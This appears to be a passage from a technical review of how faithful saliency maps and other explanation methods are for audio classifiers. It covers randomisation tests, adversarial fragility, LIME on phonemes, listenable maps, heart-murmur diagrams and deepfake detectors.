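Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether a map changes when a network loses what it has learned. They replaced a trained image network's weights, the numbers it adjusts as it learns, with random ones, working back from the output to the input in 17 steps. Along the way, they made new maps of the same pictures. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal.

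Maps made with plain gradients or Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so a network could only memorise them and had to guess on new pictures. Guided Backprop still marked sensible-looking parts of the new pictures.

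With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of scrambling, but the signs of the scores became random, so evidence for the label could turn into evidence against it. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. If the gradients are noise, the product is a noisy copy of the input. On a spectrogram with a silent baseline, the copy would show the stripes and bands of a voice even if the network had learned nothing about voices. A display that colours scores by size and ignores their sign would hide the change in signs.

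Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output.

A method that fails these tests is a poor tool for finding faults in a network, because its maps would look the same with or without them. Passing means much less, since a program that used the weights to generate random scores would also pass. Its scores would change when the weights did.

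A failed sanity check can also mislead. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a map of an untrained network may mark the digit just as the correct map does. They therefore built tasks in which they knew what the map should mark. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the pictures, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both networks were right 99 per cent of the time. Guided Backprop marked the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both maps clearly differed from the map of an untrained network.

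Yona and Greenfeld conclude that randomisation tests are too weak to show which method is better, and they suggest comparing methods on the task at hand. Their objection probably applies to many speech recordings, because a single word spoken in a quiet studio is the only sound in its clip, much as the digit is the only object in its picture.

### Redrawing a map while the label stays

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) kept the network fixed and changed the picture. It searched for changes too small for a person to see that would alter the map but not the label. In one example, the network still labelled a picture "trailer truck", but the brightest part of the map moved from the truck to a cloud above it. The paper tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT on 512 pictures. Integrated Gradients was the hardest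 to disturb, but all three methods were vulnerable.

Even when Ghorbani and colleagues shifted each pixel randomly up or down by a small fixed amount, the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30 per cent on average. But the overall shape of the maps changed little. As with the nine speech classifiers, comparing only the top-ranked parts can exaggerate the difference between two maps.

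The two maps in such a pair may both be right. A gradient measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input, and Ghorbani and colleagues say that this sensitivity differs between the two pictures. They attribute the difference to the network's fragility rather than to the method. A saliency map therefore describes one particular recording and may not hold for another that sounds the same.

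Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, repeated the experiment with sound, using 100 recordings and three networks that detect computer-generated songs. They searched for noise that would shift the map, penalizing noise that changed the label or exceeded the masking threshold, the level below which louder sounds make a quieter one inaudible. They attacked Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Both kinds of map shifted while the predicted labels stayed the same.

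The altered recordings had median scores between 3.8 and 4.4 on a standard automatic scale of sound quality with a maximum of 4.5. Recordings altered by an attack that took no account of hearing scored about 2.8. Dense rock and electronic music was the easiest to manipulate, perhaps because it can hide more noise, and sparse classical and acoustic recordings were the hardest.

Kitłowski and colleagues did not ask listeners whether they could hear the noise. They also ranked the networks and attacks without reporting how far the maps moved, and they did not test random noise of the same strength. The experiment doesn't show that maps of ordinary recordings are wrong, but it gives a reason for caution when a map is offered as evidence that a recording is fake, because whoever supplied the recording could have altered it to change the map.

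### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that if a method is both complete and linear, users can, in general, do no better than guessing when they use its scores to predict how the model would respond if a part of the input changed. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions from each part, every part gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages over combinations of parts.

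Suppose that two models respond only to the loudness of one word, which is the only part being scored. Both output 0.2 when the word is silent and 0.8 at its actual loudness, so completeness fixes the word's score at 0.6 in both. The first model's output rises steadily as the word gets louder. The second model's output climbs to 0.9 at half the actual loudness, then falls back to 0.8 at the actual loudness. Making the word slightly louder than it is raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, even though the word has the same score in both.

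Linearity extends this argument to inputs with many parts. A neural network of moderate size can represent curves like these, so any rule for inferring the answer from the scores will fail for some network. "No better than guessing" describes this worst case, not every Integrated Gradients map of a real network, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with tabular data and images.

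The theorem also does not apply to plain gradients, Grad-CAM or LIME, which are not complete in this sense. It covers only changes near the actual input, in a range that excludes the baseline. In the example, the score of 0.6 correctly gives the effect of silencing the word altogether. When parts interact, a score can be wrong even about the effect of removing a part completely. In the earlier case where the output was the smaller of two inputs, Integrated Gradients gave the larger input no credit, but setting that input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

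The theorem also applies to contrastive maps made with Integrated Gradients, because subtracting the map for "happy" from the map for "angry" gives a map that is complete and linear for the difference between the two outputs. The theorem does not cover the contrastive maps of emotion and of grammatical gender, because they were made with Grad-CAM and masking, but that does not make those methods accurate.

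Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to find out whether a louder word would change an emotion label, a researcher can make the word louder and run the model again.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for rankings of strongly correlated features. When equally good models rely on different features, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the next, so it cannot also be stable unless it sometimes leaves two features unordered. Neighbouring moments of a recording are strongly correlated, so this is likely to be a problem for fine-grained maps of sound.

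### Finding a phoneme in a sentence

For some audio tasks, researchers have a good idea of what a correct map should mark. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, tested LIME on a system that transcribes phonemes. They used recordings of 630 speakers reading the same sentence, taken from TIMIT, a collection in which language experts have marked the start and end of each phoneme. For each transcribed phoneme, LIME masked random segments of the recording and ranked them by how much masking changed that phoneme. The ranking counted as correct if the segment the experts had marked came near the top.

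Wu and colleagues tried three versions. The first masked segments anywhere in the sentence. The second masked only segments within a short sliding window, because distant sounds should have little influence on a phoneme. The third also used a window but replaced the experts' segments with equal 70-millisecond slices.

| Version of LIME | Correct segment ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
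|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| Sliding window | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| Sliding window, equal slices | 86% | 96% | 97% |

Random rankings reached no more than 3, 12 and 16 per cent, so all three versions did better than chance. The equal slices led partly because of how the rankings were scored. Nearly 40 per cent of the experts' segments overlapped with more than one slice, and Wu and colleagues counted a ranking as correct if it included any of those slices, which they believe made high scores easier to reach.

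The experts' marks also show only when a phoneme was spoken, and the system may have used more than that stretch of audio to recognise it. Neighbouring sounds affect how a phoneme is pronounced, and the system has a model of which phonemes tend to follow one another. If the system identified a mumbled vowel mainly from the consonant after it, a faithful map would mark the consonant and fail the test. The whole-sentence version ranked the correct segment first for 42 per cent of men's phonemes and 35 per cent of women's. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, 70 per cent of which came from men. The gap may mean that LIME worked less well on women's voices, or that the system relied more on context to recognise their phonemes.

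Comparing maps with listeners' judgments tests whether the maps are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the model. In *XSQ-AST*, Heritage, Resti and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people to highlight the faulty parts of 30 synthetic speech clips, then made saliency maps for a network that rates speech quality. With the best overall method, the median correlation over time between the maps and the listeners' highlights was 0.44. Such a comparison is useful if the aim is to find faults that people notice.

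### Planting the cause of a mistake

In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) used a network that detects whether a short excerpt of music contains singing. They made adversarial examples, which are recordings with tiny changes designed to flip the network's answer. Because they had made the change that flipped the answer, they knew where to look for the cause.

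They divided each spectrogram into 20 blocks, five along the time axis and four along the frequency axis, and used LIME to rank the blocks from 8,192 masked versions of each excerpt. A preliminary check had suggested that this many versions were enough for repeated runs to give stable rankings. In a first, easy trial, they drew shapes on spectrograms until the network detected singing, and LIME correctly located the drawings.

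In the main trials, which used the tiny changes, Praher and colleagues took the original excerpt and applied the change only in the three blocks that LIME had ranked highest. If those blocks explained the mistake, the network should have made it again. It did in 21 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the direction of the flip and on whether they had changed the waveform or the spectrogram. For almost any number of blocks, they flipped more answers by choosing the blocks where the change was largest than by following LIME's ranking.

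In some excerpts, changing a single block was enough to flip the network's answer. LIME ranked that block first in less than half of these excerpts. A random choice would be right one time in 20, so LIME may still have done better than chance, but a user who relied on its top-ranked block would have looked in the wrong place more often than not. LIME's measure of how well its weighted sum fits the network was little help in spotting these errors, because it was only slightly higher, on average, when the right block came first.

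Praher and colleagues conclude that LIME cannot reliably find the most relevant parts unless they are obvious. Some of the misses, however, may be correct answers to a different question. Suppose that altering one block raised the network's output for "singing" from 0.45 to 0.55, crossing the boundary between the two answers at 0.51. A guitar melody that sounds a little like a voice might contribute 0.30 both before and after the change, so LIME would rank it above the altered block, which added only 0.10. That ranking correctly identifies what most supports "singing" in this excerpt, and is wrong only as an explanation of why the network's answer changed.

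That question is contrastive, but it contrasts two recordings rather than two labels. LIME's masks replaced each block with the average value of the spectrogram, while the test compared it with the same block before the change. Filling the masked blocks from the original excerpt would have matched the method to the question. If LIME still missed the altered block, the case against it would be much stronger.

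### Removing bands from the sound of a machine

Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, measured what a network depends on and checked its saliency maps against the result. The network detects faults from the sound of 14 types of machine, including fans, bearings and toy trains. It is trained on recordings of normal operation and scores how unusual each new recording sounds. Buck and colleagues divided the frequencies up to 8,000 hertz into five equal bands and measured how much the score changed when they removed each one. They then checked whether the bands whose removal changed the score most were also the ones the maps marked most strongly.

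The table gives the rank correlations between the two orderings. Occlusion here applies Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square to a spectrogram. SmoothGrad adds different random noise to several copies of the input and averages their gradients.

| Method | Average over all machines | Lowest for any machine | Highest for any machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
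| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

Buck and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion had an advantage because it works in the same way as the test. Both set part of the spectrogram to zero and measure the change in the score. If zeros disturb the network for a reason unrelated to the machine, the effect will appear in both and raise the correlation. The comparison between the other three methods is fairer. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients did about equally well on average, but Grad-CAM was much less predictable. It ordered the bands almost perfectly for toy cars but tended toward the reverse order for toy trains.

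The reported significance levels are hard to interpret. For band saws, a correlation of 0.090 has a p-value of 0.000, while a correlation of 0.640 has a p-value of 0.120. These p-values cannot both be right if both correlations rest on the same number of observations. The test also ignores time, so a map could rank all five bands correctly and still mark the wrong moments of the recording.

### A stable map that may explain nothing

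Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, studied a detector of fake voice recordings, which may be synthetic speech or genuine speech replayed through a loudspeaker. The detector combines a large pretrained speech network with acoustic measurements chosen by hand, such as irregularities in the voice and the energy in different frequency bands. An attention mechanism determines how strongly each of six groups of measurements draws on each of the network's 13 layers. The resulting grid of weights maps measurements to layers, so it cannot show which part of a recording mattered. It is useful here because Won tested its stability and faithfulness separately.

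The map barely changed when Won recalculated it on 200 random resamples of the test recordings. The rank correlation between the maps averaged 0.99, and the same cell had the highest weight every time. All the maps came from one trained copy of the model, so these results do not show whether retraining would change the map.

To test faithfulness, Won blocked one layer at a time from the attention mechanism and measured how much the detector's error rate rose. For replayed speech, blocking layers with more attention tended to raise the error rate more, with a correlation of 0.62. For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 layers. Won also switched off the whole branch of hand-chosen measurements. The error rate rose from 2.00 to 2.76 per cent for replayed speech but fell from 2.19 to 1.52 per cent for synthetic speech. The map for synthetic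 speech therefore described a part of the detector that slightly raised its error rate.

The attention weights may still be right despite the lack of correlation. Neighbouring layers carry similar information, so when one is blocked the others may compensate, making an important layer look unimportant. Won suggests blocking several adjacent layers together.

### What deletion tests measure

Most of these experiments remove something and watch the output. The output may change only because the input has become unfamiliar, a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues described for images. For example, no real fan would produce a band of zeros in its spectrogram, so the network may score the recording as unusual because of the gap itself rather than the loss of those frequencies.

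One remedy is to remove the marked parts from the training recordings too and retrain the model, so that it is used to such gaps when it is tested. Wu and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation. It also tests whether a model can learn the task without the removed evidence, rather than whether the original model used that evidence. In the earlier example, a model recognises angry clips by the hum of a recording device. If researchers remove the hum from every clip and retrain, the new model may learn to use the voice and be just as accurate. They could then conclude that the hum did not matter, although the original model relied on it completely.

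When Buck and colleagues trained and tested the network without the highest band, its average detection score on one set of machines rose from 73.5 to 76.8 per cent. That band was evidently unnecessary for those machines, but the original network may still have responded to it. The paper is also unclear about whether the network was retrained for the correlations with the maps. Its overview says that it was retrained for each missing band, but the detailed method describes only setting the band to zero. If the network was retrained, the correlations compare one network's maps with the behaviour of other networks. If it was not, they include the network's reaction to the zeroed band.

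The random comparisons and familiar masks described earlier limit the side effects of removing parts of the input, while other methods avoid removal. Praher and colleagues added a tiny adversarial change to a real recording as a known cause, so their test inputs had no gaps, although LIME still needed gaps to compute its ranking. Such changes are unnatural, and an explanation method that misses them might do better with a cough or a siren. Purpose-built tasks like those of Yona and Greenfeld use causes that people can recognise, but success on a simple task may not carry over to a harder one.

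The table brings the results together. A dash means that none of the experiments in this section tested the method in that way.

| Method | Randomised image network | Small changes to the input | Audio with a known or measured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changed, as it should | Map changed (images) | – |
| Guided Backprop | Map hardly changed, but was correct on purpose-built tasks | – | – |
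| Grad-CAM | Map changed, as it should | Map changed (songs) | Moderate on machine sounds, wrong for some machines |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the picture looked similar | Map changed, though it was the hardest to disturb (images) | Moderate on machine sounds |
| SmoothGrad | Map changed, as it should | – | Weakest on machine sounds |
| LIME | – | – | Good on phonemes with short slices, poor on altered music |
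| Occlusion | – | – | Best on machine sounds, in a test that favours it |

Every method has failed at least one check, and nobody has run all of them on the same audio task. Grad-CAM shows that a method can pass one check and fail another. Its maps depend on the network's weights, but on some machines they highlighted the wrong frequencies. The masking methods did best when the cause was large and the masks were about the same size as the cause. This fits the earlier finding that masking whole words gave more consistent maps of spoken commands.

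None of these experiments tested a map made with a named foil. The closest evidence is the flip rates from speech translation, which come from deletion. A purpose-built task could avoid that weakness. Researchers could add a burst of noise to every clip in two classes, then add a high tone to the clips in one class and a low tone to those in the other. They would train a network to distinguish the two classes from each other and from clips with no added sounds. The burst would help the network recognise either class but not choose between them. An ordinary map could reasonably mark both the burst and the tone, while a contrastive map should mark only the tone. Zhang and Lim's discount formula would probably leave some of the burst on the map, because it keeps part of any evidence that target and foil share.

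## Playing the map as sound and drawing the heart murmur: two alternatives to the heatmap

Even a map that passes every check shows only where the evidence lies, not what the network detected there. Some researchers argue that the location is of little use without that information, so they have tried to present the evidence in a form people can recognise. They play the marked part of the recording aloud, draw a diagram that the reader's profession already uses, or measure and name the acoustic properties of the marked part.

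### Passing a score back through the network

Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, collected AudioMNIST, a set of 30,000 recordings in which 60 people each say the ten English digits 50 times. They trained networks on it and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the network's output score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on until every input value has a share.

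Each unit adds up contributions from the layer below, and its relevance is divided in proportion to them:

relevance passed from unit j down to unit i = (contribution of i to j ÷ sum of all contributions to j) × relevance of j

A lower unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the units above it. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two lower units. Those units then get shares of 0.6 and 0.2. If the contributions were 3 and −1, the shares would be 1.2 and −0.4, and the negative share would count as evidence against the output. The shares add up to 0.8 in both cases. But if the contributions nearly cancel, say 3 and −2.9, the shares become 24 and −23.2. Practical versions of the method therefore adjust the rule for some layers.

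One network took spectrograms as input and another took waveforms. Becker and colleagues trained one copy of each to name the digit and another to identify the speaker's gender. The spectrogram versions were right about 96 per cent of the time on both tasks, for speakers who were not in the training data.

The digit map and the gender map of the same spoken "zero" marked different areas, so the maps depended on the task as well as the sound. Most of the relevance in the gender maps lay at low frequencies, which Becker and colleagues took to mean that the network used pitch and its lowest harmonics. Although they had built the network themselves, they could not tell what it was responding to in the digit maps, because they could not easily connect the marked areas to phonemes.

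### Stretching the frequency axis

Becker and colleagues tested their idea about pitch by scaling the frequency axis of the recordings' spectrograms. They stretched it by a factor of 1.5 for men and shrank it by a factor of 0.66 for women, so that each voice's pitch roughly matched that of the opposite gender. The network's accuracy fell to 20.3 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It usually gave the opposite label, which is strong evidence that it used something the scaling had altered.

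That something may not have been pitch, because stretching the axis moves every frequency in the voice. A man with a pitch of 120 hertz and a formant at 500 hertz would end up with 180 and 750. Women's pitch and formants are both higher on average, so both changes push the network towards "female". A network that ignored pitch and used only formants could have failed in the same way. The result therefore does not conflict with the evidence that speech translation models rely more on formants. It is also weak evidence about the maps, because Becker and colleagues changed the whole spectrogram, including the areas that the maps had left dark.

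Becker and colleagues tested the maps more directly on the waveform network by setting 1 per cent of the values in each recording to zero. The network's accuracy on digits fell from 92.5 per cent to 92 when they chose the values at random, to 85 when they chose the loudest, and to 77 when they chose those with the highest relevance. The maps evidently contained information beyond loudness, although removing the loudest values lowered accuracy about half as much as removing the most relevant ones.

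On the gender task, accuracy began to fall only after 60 per cent of the values had been zeroed at random. Becker and colleagues suggest that the waveform networks may rely on the envelope, the overall rise and fall of the signal, which survives scattered gaps. A map with 8,000 separate scores shows such a property poorly, even if every score is right.

### Letting people hear the marked part

A simple way to make a map audible is to turn the volume up where the scores are high and down where they are low. Becker and colleagues propose audible heatmaps in the 2023 revision of their paper, *AudioMNIST*. According to Das and Hitzler's summary, they argue that people may find explanations of sound easier to interpret by ear. The revision's user study also favoured audible explanations over visual ones. But a person who recognises a spoken "nine" from the marked part has used their own hearing,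 and may still not know how the network recognised it.

Audible maps have more to offer when several sounds overlap, because they can isolate the one that mattered. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, train a second network, the decoder, to do this. The classifier first labels the clip. The decoder reads the classifier's four deepest layers and produces a mask, which keeps some points of the spectrogram and removes the rest. Software then turns the masked spectrogram back into sound, reusing the fine timing of the original recording. During training, the classifier processes both the kept part and the remainder, and the decoder learns to minimise

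error on the kept part − error on the remainder + a penalty for large masks

with a weight on each term. "Error" here means the distance from the classifier's own label for the full clip, whether or not that label was correct. A good mask therefore keeps enough sound for the classifier to repeat its answer and leaves a remainder from which it cannot. Without the penalty, the decoder could simply keep everything.

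Paissan and colleagues tested the maps on a classifier of 50 kinds of environmental sound. With noisy clips like those used in training, the classifier gave the kept part the same label as the full clip in only 42 per cent of cases, so most of the sounds offered as explanations did not themselves produce the label they were meant to explain. For mixtures of two clips, the labels matched in 81 per cent of cases. When the researchers applied the masks directly to the classifier's compressed spectrograms, the labels matched in 42 per cent of cases for noisy clips and 80 per cent for mixtures, compared with 29 and 69 per cent for Grad-CAM.

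The maps were good at locating the evidence the classifier needed. In clips with added white noise, they covered 6 per cent of the spectrogram on average. Removing that part lowered the score for the predicted class by 0.33, while removing the whole spectrogram lowered it by 0.34.

These comparisons favour the decoder, because it was trained to produce the responses that the tests measure. The decoder can also create evidence, because a model may infer a class from the shape of a mask, as García-Peguinho and colleagues note. For example, a decoder could cut a narrow rising stripe out of white noise and leave a sound like a siren where there was none. In 84 per cent of the clips with white noise, the classifier was more confident about the kept part than about the full clip. Either removing distracting noise or cutting a familiar shape out of it would produce that result.

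Paissan and colleagues also scrambled the classifier's weights, as Adebayo and colleagues had done with image networks. The listenable maps changed and the Grad-CAM maps hardly did, although Grad-CAM had passed this test on images. The listenable maps' success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the decoder that produces them takes its input from the classifier's internal layers. Scrambling the weights makes that input unfamiliar, so the decoder's output would probably change regardless of what the decoder had learned.

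### What the raters were judging

Fifteen people listened to explanations of nine recordings and scored each explanation from 0 to 100. They saw the predicted label and were asked to judge how well the explanation matched the part of the recording associated with that label, and to pay attention to audio quality. Four recordings came from the website of an earlier method, *Listen to Interpret*, and five were new mixtures. The last column of the table gives the share of test mixtures for which the classifier kept its label.

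| Method | Rating, website recordings | Rating, new mixtures | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listenable maps | 59.1 | 64.0 | 81% |
| Listenable maps, fine-tuned | 59.8 | 66.7 | 70% |
| Listenable maps, fine-tuned more selectively | 63.7 | 67.2 | 74% |
| *Listen to Interpret* | 55.1 | 50.8 | 35% |

The fine-tuning trains the decoder to make the kept part sound more like the original recording. It raised the ratings slightly but made the maps less faithful. The rating differences between the three versions are small given that only 15 people took part, but they again show that an explanation can be more plausible and less faithful. The participants weren't asked to predict what the classifier would do or to notice when it was wrong.

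*LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) improved the sound by generating the explanation directly as a waveform, with a network designed to separate overlapping sources. On noisy clips like those used in training, the classifier kept its label in up to 91 per cent of cases. But one version of the system makes both this figure and the listeners' ratings hard to interpret. Its separating network was trained using the classifier's responses but receives only the recording, so it has no information about how the classifier processed the clip it is explaining. The classifier still kept its label in 86 per cent of cases, and 19 raters scored this version about as highly as the original listenable maps.

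A system can therefore score well on both measures by extracting the most recognisable sound in a clip. The versions that read the classifier's layers got higher ratings, and the best one raised the classifier's confidence in 70 per cent of clips, compared with 47 per cent without access to the layers. The internal information evidently helps, but less than a reader would conclude from the headline figure alone.

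Another extension, *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues, 2024), explains a model that compares a recording with any written label. The decoder also receives the label, so it can make one mask for "cat" and another for "baby crying" from the same clip. Playing the two masked sounds in turn would come close to an audible contrastive map. However, training also rewards the decoder for making the masked sounds differ as much as the labels do in meaning, so some of the difference a listener hears may come from the labels instead of the clip.

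More recent work has not always tested its explanations on listeners. *Listening with Attention* (2026) explains speech recognition by ranking moments of a recording, and tests the ranking by adding and removing the top moments. It lists the lack of a user study as a limitation.

### Drawing the shape of a murmur

Doctors already use drawings to describe heart sounds. A healthy heartbeat makes two sounds, "lub" and "dub", as valves close. A faulty valve can add a murmur, and medical students learn to draw how its loudness changes. In aortic stenosis, a stiff valve narrows the opening for the blood, and the murmur grows louder and then fades between "lub" and "dub", so it is drawn as a diamond. In mitral regurgitation, blood leaks backwards through another valve, and the murmur is drawn as a flat band. The sound of mitral valve prolapse begins with a click. The murmur of mitral stenosis comes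 after the "dub" and has a more complicated shape.

*Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) presents DiagramNet, a network that draws these shapes over the waveform. It first locates the murmur in the recording and makes an initial diagnosis. It then fits the shape for each of the four diseases to the murmur's loudness and measures the error of each fit. A final stage combines these errors with the initial diagnosis. On one-second excerpts, DiagramNet chose correctly among the four diseases and a normal heart 96.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.0 per cent for a basic network.

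The drawings can also serve as contrastive explanations. To explain why the diagnosis is prolapse rather than aortic stenosis, the software can draw both shapes over the recording and show that the diamond for aortic stenosis does not fit. Prolapse and mitral stenosis are harder to separate by shape, because the shape for mitral stenosis has more segments and can bend to match a prolapse murmur. Lim and colleagues instead rule out mitral stenosis by timing, since the murmur in their example comes before the "dub".

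DiagramNet bases the murmur's timing on its initial diagnosis instead of measuring it, so the timing isn't independent evidence. It places the murmur "after the dub" if that diagnosis was mitral stenosis, and "before the dub" otherwise. Its answer to "why not mitral stenosis?" is therefore partly that its initial diagnosis was something else. A doctor could check the timing by ear, find the explanation medically correct, and still be misled about how the network reached its diagnosis.

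Lim and colleagues call the drawings faithful because their position and shape closely match the murmurs that the researchers had marked by hand. This match shows that the drawings represent the recordings accurately, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis depended on them. The final stage can also use the initial diagnosis, which was more accurate than one based on the shapes.

### Seven students and forty cases

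Seven medical students in their fourth or fifth year tried the drawings and two kinds of Grad-CAM map. One map covered the spectrogram, and the other was a strip that showed only which moments mattered. For each case, the students listened to the heartbeat, looked at the waveform and gave a diagnosis. They then saw the AI's diagnosis, said whether they agreed, and then saw the explanation. They talked through their reasoning and ranked the three kinds of explanation at the end.

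| Explanation | Cases | Correct before seeing the AI's diagnosis | Correct after seeing it | Trusted the AI after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn murmur shape | 14 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Spectrogram map | 13 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Time strip | 13 | 12 | 13 | 8 |

The 8 is probably a misprint for 9, because three students' answers became correct, none became wrong, and Lim and colleagues report 32 correct initial diagnoses in total. The students did not diagnose again after the explanation, so the study cannot show whether any of the three explanations helped them diagnose. Lim and colleagues call the results formative, not conclusive.

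The students preferred the drawings, which six of the seven ranked as the most convincing. One said that the shape "aligns to what I learnt in school". Another said of the time strip, "this is more confusing to me, therefore I trust the AI less". But one student thought that spectrograms distinguished some murmurs better, and another valued their extra detail, even though spectrograms were unfamiliar.

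The trust figures suggest that the maps did more harm than the drawings did good. Lim and colleagues used only cases the AI had diagnosed correctly, so a correct answer in the fourth column means the student agreed with the AI. With the drawings, 12 students agreed with the AI and 12 trusted it after the explanation. With the spectrogram maps, 11 agreed but only 5 trusted it after seeing the map. Agreement and trust are not quite the same, and the numbers are tiny, but an unfamiliar picture seems to have made students doubt a diagnosis they had accepted.

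Some of that doubt may have been reasonable. The maps came from a separate spectrogram network, which was less accurate than DiagramNet. In one example, the time strip marked the end of the recording, which Lim and colleagues call strange. If the network relied on the end, the map was faithful and had exposed a fault that a drawing limited to the medically recognised shapes could never reveal.

A familiar drawing can also change what people notice. One student thought a murmur was level until the diamond appeared over it, then said, "I blocked out the fact that this is an up-slope/down-slope". The drawing helped because the AI was right, but a diamond wrongly drawn over a level murmur might have been just as persuasive.

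The study is therefore good evidence that medical students find a familiar drawing of what the murmur looks like more convincing than an unfamiliar heatmap of where to look. It doesn't show why, because Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of the drawing, the medical convention and the network's comparison of several hypotheses. They suggest testing the drawing against a plain phrase such as "crescendo-decrescendo murmur", but note that if each diagnosis has only one typical shape, naming the shape merely repeats the diagnosis. The drawing has the advantage that a reader can compare it with the waveform underneath.

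### Naming what a highlight contains

Most sounds have no standard diagram, but software can still measure what is in the part that the saliency map marks. Nasr and colleagues do this for emotional speech and say that their measurements add "what" and "why" to the map's "where". RexNet's verbal cues had a similar purpose but described the whole clip.

Their measurements separate the emotions less well than the contrast between anger and sadness suggests. According to the theory they use, angry, happy and fearful speech should all be loud. But the windows marked by an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation averaged only 0.36 sones for happy clips and 0.32 for fearful ones, close to the 0.35 for neutral speech and far below the figure for anger. A caption based on loudness could identify anger and little else. The captions would also depend on the saliency method. The average pitch in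 the marked parts of happy clips was 20.4 semitones above the reference note with relevance propagation and 11.9 with masking.

The "why" is also less well supported than it sounds. Nasr and colleagues take it from research on how people express emotion. The map may mark a loud window because the network detects some other property that loud speech often has. A direct test on altered recordings, of the kind Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, would help settle this.

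In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind. They used Integrated Gradients, with the average of genuine speech as the baseline, to find the moments that most influenced three detectors of synthetic speech. The maps were already contrastive because the detectors had only two possible answers, genuine or fake. Three researchers then spent a total of about 40 hours listening to 100 recordings and describing what those moments contained.

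The three detectors were about equally accurate but seemed to use different evidence. AASIST responded to background sound and suspiciously clean silence, CA-MHFA to individual speech sounds, especially hisses such as "s", and SLS to the edges of words and missing frequencies. In one fake recording, the researchers traced the three decisions to an "s", an "e", and the end of a word with the silence after it, whereas a map alone would have shown three different bright spots.

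Staněk and colleagues then altered the cues in the full set of test recordings. The table shows each detector's error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes and rejects genuine speech at the same rate.

| Change to the recordings | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06% | 5.26% | 3.98% |
| Silences made to resemble genuine silence | 5.08% | 5.32% | 4.54% |
| Loudest speech sounds smoothed over | 17.81% | 5.17% | 4.03% |

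At its original threshold, AASIST accepted 99.99 per cent of fakes after the change to the silences, while the change had little effect on CA-MHFA. This supports the researchers' descriptions of both models. But once the threshold was reset, AASIST's error rate was only one percentage point higher than before the change. The silences strongly affected its scores, but it could still separate most fakes from genuine recordings without them.

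If CA-MHFA relies on individual speech sounds, smoothing over the loudest ones should have harmed it most. Instead, its error rate fell slightly, while AASIST's more than quadrupled. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST treated the edits as signs of fakery and that CA-MHFA relied instead on other consonants and word boundaries. Both explanations are possible, but they were proposed after the result was known. The test may also have altered the wrong sounds, because the loudest speech sounds are mostly vowels and the annotators had linked CA-MHFA to hisses. The study therefore confirms one claim about what a model relies on fairly well, but it doesn't prove that CA-MHFA relies on individual sounds. Listening to the highlights alone would have established less.

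Software can also turn the highlights into sentences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, gave saliency maps of partly fake recordings to language models, which wrote explanations of what sounded wrong. Twenty people, who knew that every recording contained fake speech, rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations written from the audio alone scored 1.75 for being grounded in audible evidence, while those that also used several kinds of map from one detector scored 3.75. This is the most direct support for combining the two kinds of information, although here information about where to listen improved the description of what sounded wrong, and not the reverse.

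The recordings had labels showing which stretches were fake, so Li and colleagues could check the times given in the text. The stated interval lay wholly within a fake stretch in 5 per cent of cases without maps, 49 per cent with maps from one detector, and 30 per cent with maps from three. Yet the raters chose the three-detector explanations as the best more often than any others, and gave them 4.30 for specificity, against 3.55 for the single-detector version.

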